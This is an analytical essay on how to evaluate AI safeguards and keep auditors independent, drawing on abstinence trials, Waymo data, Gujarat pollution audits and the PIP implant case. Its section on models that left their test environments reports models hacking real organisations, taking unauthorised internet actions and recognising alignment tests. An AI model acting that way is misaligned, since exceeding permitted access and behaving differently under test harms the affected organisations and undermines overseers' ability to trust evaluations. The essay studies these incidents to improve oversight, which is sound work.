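Stan Weed, who had evaluated several abstinence programmes, told Congress in April 2008 that critics were applying a double standard. None of the 107 programmes in a review of comprehensive and condom-centred sex education had a reported increase in consistent condom use over such a long period. Weed was right that rival programmes should face the same test. But some may have had no reported increase because nobody followed their pupils for that long, and abstinence lessons would not be effective just because rival programmes failed.

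Some opponents also claimed too much. Waxman said taxpayers appeared to have paid over $1 billion for "programs that have no impact", but he was generalising from four projects.

### What an outcome evaluation needs

The trial did several things that most of the other efforts GAO examined did not. The table shows how they apply to a filter meant to stop people from using an AI model for fraud.

| Requirement | In the abstinence trial | For a fraud filter |
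|---|---|---|
| A defined result | Whether a teenager had had sex | Confirmed frauds in which the model helped |
| A comparison | Pupils who lost the lottery | Accounts that keep the old filter, chosen at random |
| A count of exposure | Who was offered lessons and who attended | Accounts and requests under each filter, on every route to the model |
| Enough cases | 2,057 young people | Thousands of accounts or more, depending on how rare fraud is |
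| Long enough follow-up | Four to six years | Long enough for victims to notice and fraudsters to adapt |
| Data the audited party does not control | A survey by independent researchers | Reports from banks, police and victims |

AI developers will find some of these requirements difficult. A developer will be tempted to measure success by the number of requests its filter refused, because it already has that number. Like a count of abstinence pledges, that number doesn't show whether the programme works, because the filter may be refusing harmless requests or fraudsters may be rewording theirs. The evaluator should write down which outcome will be measured before seeing any data, so that nobody can switch to a more flattering one later.

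An absence of harm is poor evidence for a safeguard when there is no comparison to show what would have happened without it. Contractor chats accidentally ran for months without Anthropic's biological weapons filters, and the company found no clearly concerning misuse in them. Had the filters been on, the company might have credited them with the clean record. Contractors are not typical users, so this doesn't show that the filters are useless elsewhere.

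The control group in the abstinence trial still received some teaching. An AI developer could similarly compare a new biological weapons filter with the existing one, since switching the filter off for half of a model's users would be reckless. The developer could also introduce the new filter to randomly chosen groups of accounts over several weeks. For less dangerous harms, such as spam, an evaluator could reasonably compare a safeguard with having none.

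Follow-up is difficult because developers replace their models every few months. By the time an evaluator had a year of data, the company could say, as Rector did, that the results were about an old version. The evaluator could instead track a safeguard, or the company's rate of incidents, across successive models. This would require recording each change of model, since a rise in incidents might come from a more capable model rather than a worse safeguard.

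The data are also divided between organisations. A developer can see that someone asked for a convincing letter from a bank, but not whether they sent it. If a customer then loses money, the bank can see the loss but doesn't know which model wrote the letter. To count the frauds in which the model helped, an evaluator needs records from both organisations and a lawful way to match them.

Experts told GAO that a study needs at least 100 people. Even with 100, split into two groups of 50 and with about half of them abstinent, researchers would reliably detect only differences of about 28 percentage points or more.

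### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has the kind of outcome data that most AI developers lack. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, Fortune, 2026).

That analysis has a defined result (an injury crash), a measure of exposure (miles) and a comparison (human drivers). Without the miles, a reader could not tell whether 100 crashes was good or bad. Injury crashes are also common enough to count, unlike deaths. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crash in 270 million miles, we could rule out only a rate above about 1.1 per 100 million miles. The rate for all US traffic is a little over one death per 100 million miles, so that record would barely distinguish the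 cars from ordinary drivers.

Waymo produced the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. If the cars drive on slower or better-lit streets than the humans do, some of the 82% is due to the streets. An outside auditor could choose the comparison and check the crashes against police and insurance records. The auditor would also ask how many of the miles were on freeways, since a good record in city traffic may not carry over to freeways.

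### Models that left their test environments

The break-ins of summer 2026 are also evidence about outcomes. Developers had said their test environments were isolated, but models reached real organisations from inside those environments.

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed nine days later, after the company had reviewed records of its own tests. In its September assessment, Anthropic said the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

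A presence check would have shown that a document described an isolated environment, and a conduct check would have shown that the tests took place as planned. An accuracy check, such as trying to reach an outside website from inside the environment, could have caught the fault in advance. A single break-in disproves the claim that a model has no internet access, so nobody needed a control group to conclude that the containment had failed.

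The incidents are weaker evidence about the models that customers use, because the tested models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds before release, as is usual in such tests. They also don't show whether Anthropic is more or less careful than its competitors. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report similar incidents at Meta and Google.

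Evaluators should also count different kinds of failure separately. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given it internet access on purpose, so this was a failure of the model's behaviour rather than of containment.

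The incidents are hard to turn into a rate because the result depends on which transcripts are counted. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic first used an AI agent to search 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The agent missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed in September after widening the search to 481 million transcripts. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The first rate is probably closer to what a reader wants to know, because a model with no route to the internet could not have broken into anything, but a developer that wanted to look safe would prefer the second.

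Anthropic did these searches itself. It has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. This access lets METR look for incidents that Anthropic's searches missed.

### How many trials a rare harm needs

The calculation behind the 299 refusals in a row that support a claimed rate of 99% also works for rarer failures. If an AI agent causes some serious harm in a small fraction *p* of its runs, the chance of *n* independent runs without any harm is close to e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. After *n* clean runs, an evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about

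3 ÷ *n*

By the statistical rule of three, an evaluator needs three million runs without a given harm to show that it happens in fewer than one run in a million. Even that rate may not be reassuring, since an agent that completes a billion runs a year could cause up to 1,000 such harms.

Showing that a safeguard *reduces* a harm takes a comparison between two groups, and the numbers can be large even when the harm is fairly common. Suppose 2% of accounts commit fraud under the old filter and the developer hopes that a new one will halve this to 1%. The usual formula for the number of accounts in each group is:

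*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the evaluator an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With *p*₁ = 0.02 and *p*₂ = 0.01:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The evaluator needs about 2,300 accounts in each group, or 4,600 in all. If both rates were 100 times lower, the evaluator would need about 235,000 in each. Large developers have that many users, but a laboratory test with paid volunteers could never be that large.

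These formulas assume the cases are independent. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention planned a study of about 1,500 pupils in 15 schools, each assigned at random to abstinence lessons, broader sex education or neither. Pupils in the same school influence each other, so these 1,500 would provide less information than 1,500 pupils from different schools. Similarly, 3 million runs of one agent on near-copies of one task would be much weaker evidence than the rule of three implies.

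### Catastrophes, gaming and models that suspect a test

An evaluator can test whether a safeguard works by measuring steps on the way to a pandemic, since nobody can run a trial in which the outcome is a pandemic and nobody should wait for one to happen. For example, the evaluator could ask beginners to grow a harmless microbe in a laboratory, giving half of them a model with its safeguards on and the other half the same model with them off.

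Measuring intermediate steps can mislead. In the abstinence trial, refusal skills and pledges looked like steps towards the outcome, but neither predicted it. Nobody can check which steps matter for a catastrophe that has never happened. The evaluator should therefore report the step that was measured ("fewer beginners completed the task") and not claim that the risk of a pandemic has fallen.

People can also game outcome measures. A grantee could have improved its figures by recruiting children who were unlikely to have sex anyway. An AI developer could report fewer incidents by defining them narrowly or making little effort to find them. It would then look safer because it detected less, much as a health department without a complaints database finds fewer outbreaks. To prevent this, someone outside the company should set the definition beforehand and rule on doubtful cases. The developer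 should also publish how many records it searched and how it searched them.

Another problem is that some models can recognise a test. If a model behaves well only when it suspects one, its test results will look better than its conduct with real users. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly all cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not prove that the model behaved differently as a result.

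In the summer's incidents, the models made the opposite mistake and acted as if they were in an exercise when they were in contact with real systems. Testers who tell a model that nothing is real may learn only how it behaves under that assumption. An evaluator can look for both problems by comparing how often a model does something, such as using a password it was not given, on similar tasks in tests and in ordinary use. If the rates differ, the test is a poor guide to the model's ordinary behaviour.

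### Near misses, staged trials and monitoring after release

When the harm itself is too rare or too terrible to count, an evaluator has three partial substitutes.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so a count of injury crashes would not include these events. But they revealed a fault that could injure someone.

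Near misses are more common than disasters, so an evaluator can learn from them sooner. Suppose the evaluator knows that at most one near miss in 100 leads to harm and that every harm begins as a near miss. Then 30,000 runs without a near miss would put the rate of near misses below one in 10,000, and the rate of harm below one in a million. Reaching the same limit by counting only harms would take three million runs. But this shortcut depends on both assumptions, which are hard to check for new kinds of harm.

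Near-miss reporting also depends on honesty. A company that looks hard and publishes what it finds will seem more dangerous than one that doesn't look. Anthropic's count rose from three to four because it searched again. Regulators and customers should expect reports to increase when detection improves, and should be more suspicious of a large developer that reports none.

In a staged trial, the developer releases a model or safeguard to a small group first and expands only if the results are good. This limits any damage, and if the first group is chosen at random, the evaluator can compare it with people who don't yet have access. If 10,000 people use the model and none of them causes a certain harm, the rule of three lets the evaluator conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 users would cause it. A trial of that size would reveal a common problem but could miss a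 rare one, and a determined attacker may wait for the full release. The developer should also announce in advance what result would stop the expansion, or it may explain away a bad one.

Monitoring after release is the only one of the three methods that can cover millions of cases, and because it covers real use, a model has fewer signs that it is being tested. If monitoring finds no incidents, there may have been none, or the monitor may have missed them. Anthropic's first search missed one of four known incidents, and the number of unknown incidents a search has missed can't be counted directly. An outside evaluator can estimate it by planting realistic examples in the records without telling the monitoring team. If the team finds only 15 of 20, the true number of incidents is probably about a third higher than the number it reports, provided the planted examples are as hard to find as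 real ones.

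## Choose, pay and recheck the auditor

An auditor with good access and sound methods may still not report what it finds. The audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor can see, and can hire a different one the next year. An auditor that reports bad news may lose the client, and a reputation for leniency may attract new ones.

An auditor who wants to keep a client can favor it without lying, by running fewer tests, accepting a doubtful explanation or describing a serious problem as a minor one. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. They also cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged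 investors. When both rated the same company, their ratings differed more if the agency that charged companies was likely to have more business at stake.

Duflo and colleagues then ran an experiment to find out whether auditors would report more truthfully if someone changed their incentives.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. For each audit, a private auditor visits the factory three times, for about a day each time, to measure the pollution in its wastewater and chimney smoke, and reports to the state's Pollution Control Board. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

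The system required auditors to have scientific qualifications, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to revoke the certificate of a firm that filed false reports. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

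The experiment covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to submit audits. The researchers, working with the Board, put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
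- Engineering colleges did back-checks, which are second, independent measurements of part of an auditor's work. They repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days after the auditor's.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

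Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the factories under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported under each system with what the colleges measured.

| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Smoke readings that auditors reported as just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
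| Smoke readings just under the limit in the back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The smoke readings show how auditors falsified their reports. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of the factories met the limit for particles in smoke, while the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' figures fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspiciously low. The back-checks did not show the same pattern, as they would have if factories had been cleaning their smoke just enough to comply.

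In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at factories under the new system than at those under the old one. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new system still reported far more smoke readings just under the limit than the colleges found.

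Factories under the new system also polluted less than those in the other group. Independent testers measured pollution at both groups about six months after the last audits, and the average difference was 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few very dirty factories in the other group account for part of that gap, which fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

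Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is probably because the Board threatened to close factories or cut off their electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Truthful reports led factories to clean up where the regulator was likely to act on them.

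Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Auditors' reported readings rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. They doubt that higher fees alone would have done much, because auditors could have taken the extra money and kept inventing readings. Back-checks alone would have left factories free to choose lenient auditors.

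The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. About three in ten factories submitted no audit, with little difference between the groups, so a better auditor doesn't help when a company avoids being audited. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, but their costs include only part of what factories spent on cutting pollution.

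### What could carry over to AI

The central pool would be the easiest part to copy. AI developers could pay into a fund according to their size, and the fund's administrator would hire auditors at a fixed fee, which would have to cover real testing. If the administrator paid for a week of work but expected a full audit, that would recreate the old Gujarat system, in which auditors were paid less than the measurements cost.

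Back-checks would also work for AI audits, but it would be better to check some of the claims in every audit than to check a sample of audits. A Gujarat audit team could visit up to 15 factories a year. If one audit in five gets a back-check, a team with 15 clients has about a 4% chance (0.8¹⁵) of escaping all of them, while an AI evaluator with two clients has a 64% chance. If an auditor has confirmed 50 claims and three are false, a second team that tests ten at random has about a 50% chance of finding at least one of the three. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model that the auditor tested, since results from its replacement would prove little about the original audit.

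The second team should not use an account that the developer can recognise. Factories in Gujarat knew when the auditor would visit and could turn on their filters for the day, but the teams from the colleges arrived unannounced. A back-checker who tests a model through ordinary customer accounts has a similar advantage, if the law and the developer's terms allow it.

Paying for accuracy works well for measurements, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses, but less well for judgements. If two teams have to decide whether a risk is "very low" and the first is paid for agreeing with the second, the first has a reason to give the conventional answer instead of its own.

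Random assignment is the hardest part to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms for 473 factories in the first year. The EU's Code may cover no more than 15 developers, and few organisations can test those developers' models well. A random draw among three evaluators might assign one to a developer it already advises, or give it the secrets of two direct competitors. An evaluator also needs time to learn how a company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. A regulator could exclude evaluators with conflicts, draw one from the rest and appoint it for perhaps three years. The developer could not dismiss it during that time.

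Duflo and colleagues argue that having few auditors in a market gives them better reasons to protect their reputations. But they add that US experience shows reputation is not enough without a regulator, even in very concentrated markets.

### The certified maker of faulty breast implants

In 2010 French authorities found that the manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had made breast implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. According to Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017), PIP had appointed the German company TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system for European certification. A quality system is the procedures a manufacturer follows to keep its products consistent. An auditor can examine those procedures without opening an implant, so the audit can be limited to checking that the procedures exist and, to some extent,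 that the manufacturer follows them.

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP had become insolvent, and she sought compensation from the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what European law required the certifier to check.

The European Court of Justice (2017) ruled that such a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the implants or check the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties. A certifier with no evidence of a problem could therefore have met its legal duties while patients received the wrong silicone, so it had little reason to look for problems.

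In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, the court also confirmed that the certifier's role is to protect the people who use the devices, but it left national courts to decide whether a certifier that fails in this role owes those people compensation (Palmer and Campbell, 2017).

French and German courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon found in 2013 that it was, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while the German courts that had ruled on PIP cases had all found that it was not, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. A French appeal court overturned the Toulon decision in 2015, but France's highest court set that ruling aside in 2018, and the Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

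A certificate for an AI developer's management system can leave customers in a similar position to patients who received PIP's breast implants, because the auditor doesn't have to test the model. Anyone commissioning an audit can avoid this by giving the auditor the right and the duty to run unannounced tests on the version customers use.

Liability could also counteract the client's influence, because an auditor who may have to compensate victims has a reason to check more carefully. It works best for harms that the auditor or its insurer could afford to compensate. A small evaluator could not compensate the victims of a pandemic, so the risk of being sued over one might not make it much more careful.

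### How an abstinence group came to draft the review criteria

A government that chooses and pays the reviewer can still pick one with an interest in the result. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), another part of HHS, ran the State and Community-Based Programs before ACF took them over. In 2002 HRSA hired the National Abstinence Clearinghouse, a non-profit whose mission was to promote abstinence until marriage. The Clearinghouse was to draft national criteria for reviewing abstinence materials, compile a directory of approved ones, provide training in medical accuracy and help grantees with tasks such as evaluation.

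HRSA wanted help because its officials needed guidance on whether materials met the A–H definition, and because many grantees lacked the medical background to make sure their teaching was accurate.

GAO examined the contract after a member of Congress raised concerns. It reported that HRSA used full and open competition and that five organisations bid. Three voting reviewers, all from HHS, gave the Clearinghouse the highest technical score on both its original and revised proposals. Its bid was not the lowest of the three finalists' bids, but HRSA had announced that technical merit would count most. The contract was worth about $855,000 in the first year and up to $2.7 million over three years.

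HRSA left much less evidence of how it considered conflicts of interest. Under federal rules, a conflict can arise if a contractor's other activities or relationships might impair its objectivity. The contracting officer told GAO that he reviewed the contract's purpose, the scoring criteria, the bidders' past performance and the Clearinghouse's proposal, and identified no actual or potential conflict. He did not formally document this assessment, which the rules required only if he found a substantive issue. An official who overlooked a conflict would therefore leave no record of why.

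Many officials would have seen a potential conflict of interest in asking an organisation that promotes abstinence to decide what makes abstinence materials acceptable. Choosing the organisation by competition does not remove that conflict, because the aim is to find whoever can do the work best, and a committed advocate may know the subject very well.

ACF used the resulting criteria for its 2006 review of curricula. An abstinence group might well have chosen to ask for references on contraceptive failure but not on the benefits of abstinence, though officials applying Congress's definition could have written similar criteria. The Medical Institute for Sexual Health, the Clearinghouse's subcontractor for the accuracy training, gave talks at regional conferences and answered grantees' medical questions. Nobody completed the directory of approved materials.

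AI has the same shortage of experts with no stake in the results. Many people who know how to test advanced models have worked for a developer, hope to do so or depend on developers for access. Excluding all of them might leave nobody competent. The organisation that appoints an evaluator should at least write down each candidate's interests and explain why they are acceptable, especially when it concludes there is no conflict. It should also show the draft criteria to people with opposing interests before anyone applies them.

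### Licensed evaluators, unlicensed evaluators and government testers

Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, would have the Commerce Department license the organisations that verify the largest developers' safeguards. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the tests and methods it would use. The department would also set rules on conflicts of interest and require verifiers to report their funding sources.

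A verifier would lose its licence if it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. It would also lose it if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. That rule would discourage leniency, but it might also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by listing every conceivable problem, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

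The bill has weaker rules for the separate yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own framework. The developer would choose the auditor, who would need demonstrated competence, including experience with specialists in AI safety. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, such as shares, but the developer could still pay the auditor, who could still worry about losing next year's fee.

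Anthropic has circulated another bill in Congress that would not require evaluators to have a licence. Politico published the confidential draft in October 2026. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and that it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Even a damning evaluation might then have few consequences, which matters because the factories that cleaned up in Gujarat were mainly those most likely to face severe penalties.

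Licences are most useful for evaluations that the law requires, and anyone should remain free to do and publish others. If anyone can evaluate a model and the developer chooses who does, lenient evaluators will have an advantage, as they did in Gujarat. But licensing has drawbacks too. Evaluators are scarce, and a slow or expensive application could exclude university groups and small non-profits. Officials who control licences could also favour evaluators whose conclusions they like, a real danger given how HHS has tried to redefine medical accuracy. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this danger by providing for expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licences.

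Governments can also test models themselves. The European Commission has the power to do so, and the UK AI Security Institute already does it before release. The institute does not rely on developers' fees, and it has reported bad results, as it did for Claude Mythos 5. But ministers can redirect government testers, who may also lack staff. Using both government testers and independent evaluators would make it harder for a minister or a developer to suppress a bad result.

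### Pooled funding and the right to publish

New York has adopted a limited form of pooled funding that requires large developers to help pay for its new AI office. The office could criticise a developer without losing that developer's business. A similar charge could pay for independent evaluators if the state or another body chose them.

Evaluators can also avoid taking fees from developers by relying on donations, but donations do not give them a right of access to a company. METR, a non-profit, still needed Anthropic's permission to see internal evidence in autumn 2026. An evaluator in that position may soften a report to secure access next time, even if the developer pays it nothing. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure more than a different source of funding.

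Evaluators also need the right to publish. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice accept a version of this right for outside evaluators who study their models after release. By contrast, Anthropic had a veto over one of METR's reviews but did not use it. Readers can't tell how often a veto has stopped a report, because blocked reports aren't published.

A contract can protect secrets without giving the developer a veto over publication. The developer could remove details that would help attackers or competitors, while the evaluator would keep the right to publish its conclusion, any disagreement with the developer and the fact that it did not receive certain evidence. A third party acceptable to both could settle disputes about redactions within a fixed number of days.

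### Staff who talk to evaluators

An outside evaluator often depends on employees to explain the records and suggest which ones to request. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. On 9 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni was also involved.

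OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly give more specific reasons. OpenAI also sent staff a memo about the dispute, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

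The researchers reject that account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR but gave no details, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

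In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted within the company's working norms at the time, and denied being the source of a leak to the press. They said the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak and "guessing where the line is", and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company.

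The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who gives an outsider more than the company agreed to share, and it may be unable to discuss a personnel investigation in detail. Korbak's account of what he was told would be troubling if complete, but OpenAI has not published the findings that would confirm or refute it.

Future evaluators may learn less in either case. Employees who know that a colleague lost his job after working with METR, but not which rule he broke, have reason to say as little as possible. They would answer an evaluator's questions carefully and might never mention a problem it had not thought to ask about.

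Clear rules would protect both the company and its staff. Before an audit, the company and the evaluator should agree in writing which employees can talk to the evaluator, what they can share and how. The company should also promise not to punish anyone for answering the evaluator's questions within those terms. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the summer's break-ins covers part of this by allowing employees to share confidential information.

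California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over them, but not those who report it to an outside evaluator. Until legislators add evaluators to the law, the contract has to protect staff who talk to them. The evaluator should also reserve the right to report publicly if the company dismisses or reassigns one of the evaluator's contacts during the audit or soon afterwards.
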